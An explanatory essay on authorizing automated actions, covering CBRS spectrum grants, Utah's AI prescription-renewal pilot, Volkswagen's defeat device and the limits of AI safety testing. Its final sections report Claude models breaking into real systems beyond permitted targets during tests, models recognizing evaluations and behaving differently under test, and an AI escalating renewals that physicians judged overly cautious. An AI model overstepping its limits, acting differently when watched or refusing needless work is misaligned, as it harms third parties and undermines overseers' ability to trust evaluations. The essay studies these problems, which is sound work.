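A base station first registers by sending the access system its location, antenna height, serial number, FCC ID and other details. The access system checks the FCC ID against the FCC's records and must refuse service to an uncertified device. A registered station cannot transmit yet, although the Wireless Innovation Forum, an industry group that writes the technical standards, describes successful registration as giving it a right to be authorized under a grant.

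It can then query which frequencies are available. The Wireless Innovation Forum's *Signaling Protocols and Procedures for Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS)* (2016) places this inquiry between registration and the grant. The Forum has since revised the standard, and the latest version in its *CBRS Baseline Standards for Initial Certification (Release 1)* dates from March 2022.

Next, the station requests a grant for a particular frequency range and maximum power. Google Cloud, whose parent company runs one of the access systems, accepts requests for 5 to 150 MHz in multiples of 5. If the range crosses channels with different power limits, the lowest limit applies to the whole range. In Google's example, one 10 MHz channel can support 30 dBm/MHz and its neighbour 27 dBm/MHz, so a station requesting both is limited to 27, about half the power. The access system rejects a request if its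 parameters are invalid or the spectrum is unavailable.

A successful request only reserves the spectrum. To transmit, the station must send a further request called a heartbeat, and it must keep sending heartbeats for every grant it holds. Each favourable response includes an expiry time for the permission. Nokia's *CBSD heartbeat parameters* lists a station's status as "granted" before the first successful heartbeat response and "authorized" after it.

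The access system can also respond to a heartbeat by suspending or terminating the grant. After a suspension, the station must stop transmitting but may be able to resume under the same grant. After a termination, it must give up the grant. Nokia describes a router that then blocks all traffic except messages to and from the access system, and requests a new grant once the access system confirms the release or 30 seconds have passed.

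The main time limits come partly from the FCC's rules and partly from Google's current settings. Google's settings depend on whether a station is near a "dynamic protection area", a zone that the access system must clear when a federal radar is operating.

| Event | Time limit | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Base station reports a change in its registration details | 60 seconds | FCC rules |
| Permission expires near a protection area, for grants in 3550–3650 MHz | 4 minutes after the last favourable response, with a heartbeat every 60 seconds | Google |
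| Permission expires near a protection area, for grants only in 3650–3700 MHz | 6 hours, with a heartbeat every 60 seconds | Google |
| Permission expires elsewhere | 6 hours, with a heartbeat every 30 minutes | Google |
| Base station stops, changes frequency or changes power when instructed | 60 seconds | FCC rules |
| Phones and other connected devices follow the base station's instruction | 10 seconds | FCC rules |
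| Access system confirms that stations have stopped or moved after it learns of a federal radar | 300 seconds | FCC rules |

The four-minute limit appears to follow from the 300-second rule. Suppose a base station receives permission, a sensor reports a radar a moment later, and the station then loses its internet connection. It cannot receive an instruction to stop, but its permission expires after 240 seconds. Nokia's definition of the expiry time includes another 60 seconds for stopping, so the station shuts down within 300 seconds even if no message gets through. With a working connection it should stop sooner, because the next heartbeat is at most a minute away and the station then has 60 seconds to act.

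Permission covers everything a station transmits on its assigned frequencies until the permission expires, so nobody authorizes individual calls or messages. This permission counts as action authorization if the action is defined as occupying a particular channel, at a particular power and place, for the next few minutes.

The US law firm Keller and Heckman's *Communications and Technology Alert* reports more than 440,000 base stations and 1.3 million grants on 1 May 2026. Even if every station used Google's slowest heartbeat interval, the access systems would make about 62 million decisions a day, more than any human staff could handle. By comparison, the Forum counted just over 350 approved base-station models in August 2025.

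### Why certification was not enough

Laboratory tests can measure how much power a base station emits, but they cannot predict when a navy ship will use its radar nearby. Whether a ship is doing so can change several times during the life of a certificate, or even within an afternoon. The rules rely on sensors, mostly near the coast, to detect federal signals and alert the access systems.

Other harms depend on how many stations are transmitting. For some satellite ground stations, the rules set a limit of −129 dBm/MHz on the combined signal from all base stations on the same frequencies within 150 kilometres. Suppose each of three base stations produces −133 dBm/MHz at the satellite receiver. Two of them together produce about −130, which is within the limit. All three produce about −128, which exceeds it, even though each station may be working exactly as its certificate describes. Someone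 has to track the combined signal, just as someone has to track total spending when twenty valid payments can together exceed a budget.

Keeping that total is harder because several companies run access systems. If two of them approved new stations at once without sharing information, both could use up the same remaining allowance. The FCC requires them to exchange the data they need and avoid conflicting assignments.

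All this matters more at higher power. The rules allow larger outdoor base stations, which a professional must install, up to about 50 watts of effective radiated power per 10 MHz. Smaller base stations may use 1 watt and connected devices 0.2 watts. Even these devices may operate only while they can receive an authorization signal from a base station.

Regulators have since relaxed the timing for some stations. The NTIA (2023), which manages federal use of the spectrum, told the FCC that access systems could extend the period between authorizations from 300 seconds to 24 hours. Keller and Heckman's *Telecom Alert* reports that the longer period applies outside dynamic protection areas and that the FCC expected it to make service more stable and predictable. Google's six-hour limit is stricter than it has to be. The change left many stations under the short limit. RCR Wireless cites an NTIA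 report that 45% of base stations were in counties with protection areas in January 2023.

Another change in 2024 reduced the number of stations that must stop for radars. According to Google's *SAS* (2024), the change allowed the company's access system to authorize service to about 72 million more people without periodic interruptions. After both changes, regulators still required permission to transmit, but they made it last longer or interrupted it less often where a conflict with a radar was less likely. Similarly, approval for an agent's action could last for hours if it depends on a supplier's address and for seconds if it depends on a bank balance.

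The FCC proposed more revisions in *Promoting Investment in the 3550–3700 MHz Band* (2024), and Broadband Breakfast's *Defense Department* page described another proposal in circulation in the summer of 2026.

Design approval was once enough under Part 15, but some devices now also need permission that depends on their location. The FCC's *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* (2026) concerns automated systems that determine which frequencies and power levels certain unlicensed devices may use. One proposal would let these systems account for the signal that a building's walls absorb. Under separate rules that took effect in April 2026, the FCC (2026) lets another class of 6 GHz device use more power than the weakest unlicensed devices. In exchange, each access point must determine its own location and avoid forbidden frequencies inside exclusion zones calculated by a geofencing system.

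### Storms, overload and false locations

A system that requires fresh permission can cut off harmless users when it lacks information. If the sensors cannot determine whether a federal radar is active, they must trigger protection as if it were active. In July 2026, Tropical Storm Bertha threatened the power and data connections of sensors on the Gulf coast. Federated Wireless, which runs an access system, warned that the automatic response could affect about 60,000 base stations and disconnect millions of customers. It said some of them would need the service to follow news of the storm or restore water and electricity.

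The FCC's *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026) let the company treat the protection areas as inactive while their sensors were cut off. The waiver ended on 6 August or when power and data connections returned, whichever came first. The company had to restore protection immediately if the FCC, the NTIA or the Department of War asked. The order cites 16 similar waivers since September 2022, so people have regularly had to make exceptions to the strict default. In granting these waivers, the FCC judges in advance, without sensor data, that keeping people connected in a storm is worth some risk to the radars.

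The access system can also run out of capacity. *A Study of Timing Constraints and SAS Overload of SAS-CBSD Protocol* examined how heartbeats and grant requests fail as a single access system, handling 40 or 60 requests a second, serves more base stations. If each grant needs a heartbeat every minute, a system that handles 40 requests a second can support at most 2,400 grants, and fewer once it also handles new requests. Beyond that limit, some stations would have to stop transmitting even with no radar present.

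The access system's decisions also depend on accurate information. A base station reports its own position, which must be accurate to within 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically. If it reports the wrong position, the system may approve a transmission that interferes with a nearby ground station. The FCC tries to prevent this by requiring certification, professional installation of the more powerful stations, and protection of station software against unauthorized changes.

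Certification also matters at shutdown, because the access system relies on the station to stop transmitting when instructed or when its permission expires, and cannot cut the station's power itself. Permission to transmit is therefore an effective control only if the equipment approval was sound. The FCC also approves the sensor networks and, for renewable five-year terms, the companies that run access systems. The software's decision at each heartbeat depends on these earlier decisions by people about which software and equipment to trust.

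### Radios and agents compared

For an AI agent, the Part 15 approach would mean approving the model once and restricting the agent so tightly that its mistakes are small and reversible. An agent that drafts replies in a private folder might qualify. The invoice agent is more like a base station in the shared band, because it draws on a common budget and the facts behind a payment can change after any test of the model.

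Unlike the spectrum access system, a policy gate can block a forbidden payment itself instead of relying on the agent to stop. But it must act faster. The FCC accepts up to 300 seconds of possible interference after the access system receives notice of a radar, and the interference then ends. A fraudulent transfer may be complete within that time, and withdrawing the agent's permission afterwards does not return the money.

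The comparison is weakest in how each system recognizes harm. A radio's harmful outputs can be measured in a few physical quantities, mainly power, frequency, place and time. Engineers can set limits such as −13 dBm/MHz just outside the assigned channel, test a sample against them, and calculate the combined effect of many stations. An agent's harmful outputs, such as a payment to an invented supplier or an email that admits a debt, cannot be measured this way. The access system avoids this difficulty because it does not examine the content of transmissions. A fraudulent phone call and a call for an ambulance get the same permission if they use the same channel at the same power. The invoice agent's gate has to examine the payee, the amount and the reason for the payment.

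## Drug approval, prescriptions and Utah's AI renewals

Unlike a spectrum access system assigning a channel, a prescriber needs to know about the individual user, because the safety of a medicine depends heavily on who takes it. US law therefore divides control over prescription medicines among a federal regulator, a prescriber and a pharmacist. In January 2026 Utah began testing whether an AI could take over part of the prescriber's work.

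### Three decisions about one medicine

Lisinopril is a common tablet for high blood pressure. Before a company could sell it, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed clinical trials, the manufacturing process and the proposed label. The FDA approves a drug for an indication, meaning a stated medical use, if the evidence shows that the drug works for that use and that its benefits outweigh its risks. One approval covers every tablet and every future patient, so it corresponds to certifying a model. Doctors may still legally prescribe an approved drug for a use that the FDA never reviewed.

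Lisinopril can injure or kill a fetus, and it can raise potassium to dangerous levels in people who also take certain other drugs. The label warns of both dangers, but the FDA cannot know which patients are pregnant or what else they take. The prescriber has to find out and then decide whether this patient should have the drug, at what dose and for how long. A prescription with three refills covers four purchases, so it is broader than an authorization of a single action, but it names one patient and eventually runs out. The patient then needs a renewal, which many people also call a refill but which is a new decision by a prescriber.

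The pharmacist checks the prescription against the patient's allergies and other medicines, and can call the prescriber or refuse to dispense. This can catch a problem the prescriber could not see, such as a conflicting drug from another doctor. The three parties work from different evidence, much as Clark and Wilson wanted different employees to handle an order, a delivery and a payment.

### When approval of the product is enough

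Anyone can buy aspirin without the second decision, a prescription. The Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951 set the line between prescription and over-the-counter drugs. Until then, manufacturers largely decided which of their drugs needed a prescription, and one company might require one for a drug that another sold over the counter.

The amendment requires a prescription for any drug that is safe to use only under the supervision of a licensed practitioner. A drug may be unsafe without supervision because of its "toxicity or other potentiality for harmful effect", the method of its use (such as an injection that takes skill), or the "collateral measures necessary to its use" (such as regular blood tests). A prescription is also required if the FDA's approval limits the drug to use under professional supervision. Under the statute, a pharmacist may refill a prescription only if the prescriber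 has authorized it.

For over-the-counter sale, the FDA expects that ordinary buyers can recognize their condition, follow the label and use the drug safely without a clinician, and that few will misuse it. Many older ingredients qualify under a general FDA standard, without separate approval of each product. A single decision then covers millions of purchases. This works partly because the drugs have low toxicity, but also because buyers already know most of the relevant facts, such as whether they have a headache or an aspirin allergy, and the label explains what to do with them.

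Whether a drug needs a prescription can depend on the dose. In the United States, 800 mg ibuprofen tablets require a prescription but 200 mg tablets don't, just as a low-power radio needs no individual licence. A few over-the-counter drugs still involve a check at each sale. The decongestant pseudoephedrine is safe enough for self-treatment, but criminals can turn it into methamphetamine, so federal law requires sellers to check buyers' identity and caps the amount one person may buy in a day.

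In December 2024 the FDA issued a rule, effective 27 May 2025, for drugs that fall between the two groups. It covers a "nonprescription drug product with an additional condition for nonprescription use". A company can use this route if a label alone would not ensure that people choose or use the drug correctly. The buyer must first meet a condition, for example by answering questions in an app that allows the purchase only if the answers show that the drug is suitable. The FDA approves the drug and the condition together, and a version with the same ingredient but without the condition can remain prescription-only. The approved procedure, rather than a clinician, checks each buyer.

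### What Utah agreed to

Doctronic, founded in 2023, offers medical advice through a chatbot and video visits with human doctors. Its AI also renews prescriptions for Utah residents. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for one company for a limited time, which is called a regulatory sandbox. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title includes the word "Draft".

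Utah promises not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice while Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions within the agreed limits. The agreement includes a disclaimer that this is not an endorsement or approval of the technology, but in practice it works as a model certification.

The agreement does not change federal law, including the 1951 requirement of a licensed practitioner. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). To address the legal difficulty, the state puts a licensed physician's name on every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the physician approves each renewal directly or through a protocol for the AI. When a protocol is used, a physician may be the official prescriber of a renewal that no physician has read. Utah cannot settle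 by contract whether this satisfies the federal statute.

The agreement lists 192 drugs and combinations, including lisinopril, that range from vitamins and allergy tablets to contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances, which are drugs the law restricts because people may abuse them. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, from the list.

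### How the AI decides on a renewal

A patient first proves their identity through an outside verification company and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug, dose and name from the picture. If it cannot match them to the patient, it declines to help and gives an address for technical support. Otherwise it checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a newer prescription. If Surescripts shows a different dose, the AI sends the case to a physician.

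The AI then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the treatment requires. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It must escalate complicated cases and those with conflicting information or signs of harm from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

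Each patient therefore still gets an individual decision, unlike someone who takes aspirin from a shelf. If physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, the state will rely on its certification of a system that itself authorizes prescriptions. The spectrum access system has a similar role, but it uses sensors and records that the base station does not control. Doctronic's AI both interviews the patient and judges the interview, so if it fails to ask about pregnancy, it makes its decision without that information. Once renewals go out without prior review, the pharmacist is the only independent professional who sees them before the patient gets the drug.

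### From full review to sampling

The signed agreement reduces the physicians' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before it reaches a pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, after release |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review |

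A human prescriber authorizes individual renewals only in phase one. In phase two, a physician may discover a bad renewal and contact the patient, but the patient may already have taken the tablets.

Accounts differ on whether the first 250 reviews are counted overall or for each class of drug because the state changed the rule. The original agreement counts 250 patients overall. Under the later rule, described in the state's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group. Moving to phase two also requires the office's approval. Counting by group closed a serious gap, because under the original wording 250 patients with blood pressure tablets could have qualified the AI to renew blood thinners without prior review.

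The agreement's drug list has nine classes. If each class is a group, physicians will review at least 250 prescriptions per group, or 2,250 in total, before the last group advances. But a group can include many different drugs. The cardiovascular class has more than 40 entries, so 250 prescriptions spread evenly among them would give about six for each.

The agreement lists the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores for them. The office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a tool ordinarily must reach a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring.

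### What 250 reviewed cases can reveal

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of serious errors is then below about 3/250, or 1.2%, with 95% confidence. A perfect record would therefore be compatible with about one serious error in every 83 renewals. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the reviewers would have a 78% chance of finding no serious errors.

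Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. A rate of one serious error per 1,000 renewals would produce about 20 serious errors in 20,000 renewals. If all 1,250 cases in the first two phases of the original plan had no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate would fall to 0.24%, or about one in 417.

These figures assume that the cases are independent, that they resemble later ones and that the reviewing physicians recognize every serious error. The last assumption is doubtful, because the physicians mostly see what the AI collected. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney disease and the AI does not find it, the file may look sound to both the AI and the physician.

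Sampling in phase three catches recurring errors more reliably than isolated ones. If a month's renewals contained ten serious errors, a random 5% sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. A common fault would still show up over several months, but sampling would probably catch a rare one too late to help the patient, or miss it.

### Results from the first five months

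Utah published results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician looked at the case. Either the first or the second physician accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

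The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 22 |
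| AI escalated and the physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated and the physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 1,000 is only for illustration. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the actual number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. Without that number, nobody can calculate a margin of error for the 91%.

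Doctronic's own physicians judged the renewals. The 97% figure is also biased in the AI's favor, because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not accepted, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. In a fairer test, independent physicians would also review a random sample of the accepted renewals and question some of the patients themselves.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that state officials prepared for the medical board, defends the results by noting that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This comparison matters because no system can agree with every physician if physicians disagree among themselves. But a system that often agrees with physicians on ordinary cases could still occasionally make a dangerous mistake that a physician would not. The slides rate the risk in the disagreements as generally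 mild and report that an independent evaluation has begun.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Because a physician approved every renewal, this is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. An outside security test found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system. The office considered the safeguards adequate for typical users and pointed to hard stops against dispensing controlled substances. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

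The pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its first term ran until October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office.

### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service was live. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members called for its immediate suspension. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without this review, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

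The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI has to carry out the same assessment as a clinician, and that a physician was approving every renewal in phase one. The state could also change or cancel the pilot if it failed to meet safety benchmarks. This was a good answer about current safety, since a physician still authorized each renewal, but it did not address the board's objection to the later phases, when the AI's assessment will have to suffice. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

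The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote of the later phases that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses significant problems. It also warned that physicians may trust the AI's recommendations too readily. If they do, the phase-one reviews are weaker evidence for ending phase one than they seem.

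Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians use the end of a prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems. An AI could make the right decision on every renewal and still eliminate those visits. The agreement limits consecutive renewals, which preserves some of these visits.

### Missing records and the cost of delay

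Critics also objected that the AI works without the patient's full medical record. In a May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) conceded much of this. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy supplied, but a full record may show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a specialist's decision to stop the drug. The office accepted that such information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

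The office argued in its defence that other routes to a renewal also do without the full record. Busy clinics may approve requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization if the drug is not a controlled substance. The refill can cover 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The memorandum acknowledges that this precedent is limited, because the pharmacist speaks to the patient and may know their history. An emergency supply also gives a prescriber time to decide, whereas Doctronic's renewal is the prescriber's decision.

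Refusing a renewal also has risks. A person with high blood pressure may run out of tablets while waiting for a doctor, and according to the memorandum, new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The memorandum also cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year, though only some of those deaths result from difficulty in getting a renewal. A fair comparison therefore has to count missed treatment as well as wrong approvals.

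The office considered requiring either access to a patient's full record or a free video visit. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of the two, and that it record the reasons of those who declined both. It argued that a strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot was meant to help, citing an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

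It proposed stricter conditions for riskier drugs. Before each renewal of the blood thinner apixaban, the AI would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and a yes to any of these would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and a physician would see the patient at about day 90. Release would also require current laboratory results. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's claim that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. It does follow the logic of the 1951 test, since blood tests are a "collateral measure" and somebody has to confirm that they were done.

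### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals, because the company was in practice exercising clinical judgement. The state now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

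The named physician's position is less clear. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this person as an accountable practitioner whose licensing standards are unchanged. But under the signed agreement, the licensing division will not enforce several professional conduct rules against a physician whose only role in a renewal is as its named prescriber. The patient can still sue, but the physician may have made no decision about that patient and may face no professional discipline for the result.

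In commentary quoted by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argued for a licensing system for medical AI with common standards. Licensing would make certification more demanding, but licensed human doctors still examine each patient before prescribing.

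### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots. These could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). One covers initial prescriptions for acne (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). No doctor has already diagnosed the patient or chosen the drug, so the AI has to do both.

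The state compensated by choosing a task with less potential for harm and setting stricter conditions. Nolla Health may treat only mild acne in adults, and only with topical products such as creams. Its system must block or escalate severe cases and pregnant patients. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. The company can apply to have physicians review prescriptions weekly, after they are released, only if the AI misses none of its hard stops across hundreds of cases and agrees with physicians in at least 95% of cases, a threshold that Doctronic's 91% would not meet.

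Later, physicians will review at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Any severe adverse event or critical system failure must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours, and either one returns the system to full physician review.

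## Volkswagen's diesel cars and what testing an AI model can show

Utah's phased reviews depend on the AI treating later patients much as it treated those whose cases physicians checked. Vehicle regulators long made a similar assumption. A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a model in the United States, and type approval to sell it in the European Union. Regulators base both decisions on tests of a few units, as they do with radios. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met emissions limits in the tests but exceeded them on the road.

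### How the software detected a test

The standard emissions test takes place indoors. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds while the car's driven wheels turn on rollers and instruments collect the exhaust. The fixed schedule lets regulators compare cars, but it makes the test easy to recognize. Volkswagen's engine software tracked the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

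The software ran the emissions controls at full strength when the readings matched a test and weakened them on the road. This saved fuel, reduced wear and, in later models, used less of the fluid that cleans the exhaust. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog, at up to 40 times the US standard. US law prohibits such software as a "defeat device".

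### How road tests exposed it

In a 2014 study, researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them in ordinary traffic. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed an emissions test on rollers in a California laboratory, so a broken part could not easily explain their higher emissions on the road.

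The researchers had found two sets of measurements that did not match, but they had not found the software. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) spent more than a year pressing Volkswagen for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. CARB then tested updated cars using its own schedule, which ran one part of the standard test repeatedly, and saw emissions rise during the test.

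The regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the results. Volkswagen then admitted that the cars' software had a second set of engine settings intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The formal notice of 18 September 2015 covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 (CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

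### What regulators changed

Within days, the EPA wrote to carmakers that it was adding tests to find defeat devices, Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported. The EPA did not tell them what the tests would be.

The EU was already preparing an on-road test, and from September 2017 new types of car had to pass it as well as the laboratory test. The route can vary within broad limits on speed, temperature and altitude, so software cannot detect the test simply by checking for one known schedule. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly to allow for errors in portable instruments. The EU later reduced that margin.

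EU Regulation 2018/858, which took effect in September 2020, added market surveillance, or checks on vehicles already on sale. Each member state must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered there in the previous year. The European Commission can also test cars, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to 30,000 euros per vehicle. Enforcement had previously depended mainly on the national authority that granted the approval.

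None of these rules requires permission for an individual journey. One trip adds very little pollution, and regulators can recall cars whose design fails a later check, so better testing was a sensible remedy. Better testing is less adequate for the invoice agent, because a single payment to a thief can cause the full loss before anyone checks a sample of the agent's work.

### Four gaps between a passed test and the next action

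Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Such a score can fail to predict an agent's next action for at least four reasons.

| Gap | How it could affect the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Too few trials | The agent pays the wrong account once in 5,000 invoices, and the testers tried 1,000 |
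| Unrepresentative conditions | None of the test invoices contained a prompt injection |
| Different behaviour under test | The agent checks bank details more carefully when the suppliers look invented |
| Change after approval | The provider replaces the model four months after the test |

Volkswagen's fraud depended on its cars behaving differently under test. Repeating the roller test a thousand times would have measured laboratory emissions more precisely without exposing the software. But many other manufacturers' diesels also polluted more on the road, often just because the laboratory schedule was gentler than real driving. A difference between test and use therefore doesn't show whether the product was built to cheat or the test was unrepresentative, and these problems need different remedies.

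### The rule of three

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step approximates ln(1 − p) as −p, which is close when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, which gave the 1.2% limit for Utah's 250 reviews.

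After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is one in 1,000. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could take 10 harmful ones every day without contradicting its perfect record. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one harmful action a day takes 30,000 clean trials, and lowering it to one a year takes about 11 million, as many as the actions the agent takes in three years. A single failure among the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 16 harmful actions a day.

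With automated testing, a certifier might well run 30,000 tests, but making them independent is harder. If the testers write 30 invoices and make 100 versions of each by changing names and sums, the agent may handle all the versions of an invoice alike. The 3,000 trials then provide little more information than 30 would, and the bound is close to 10%. The rule also assumes that future invoices come from the same mixture as the test invoices, which isn't true when there is fraud.

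### Conditions nobody tested

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had given each model a fictional target, asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target and attacked it. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the main public source of Python code. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

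Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved without going beyond the permitted targets. When Anthropic later built such a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. A model can pass all of its developer's tests and still fail most of the time in a situation they didn't cover.

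Anthropic has added the situation to its tests and expects that other gaps remain. It says that how to build tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem. It also thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to break into anything and released models have safeguards that these lacked.

### Models that recognize tests

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, but a language model can develop this ability without anyone planning it, because tests often have recognizable features such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or an unusually easy opportunity to misbehave. If those features change what the model does, the test results will mislead the certifier, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

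Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 samples from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one sample of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it affects the model's behaviour, and Anthropic now looks for such effects inside its models. LessWrong contributor cheema describes the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared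 with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, we cannot tell from these figures whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so we cannot use them to correct the test results.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, directly compared agents' behavior in tests and in real work at OpenAI. They studied long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models they examined did worse in tests than in comparable real work, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in tests than on the road.

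Their explanation is that a model's results depend on what it takes the test to be about. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong. The models that most often misidentified the purpose also had the largest gaps between their behavior in tests and in use. An agent might treat an exercise as a measure of persistence and push past a warning that it would respect at work. This is fairly good news about the six models, but a certifier relying on such tests could reject a sound agent or rank two agents in the wrong order.

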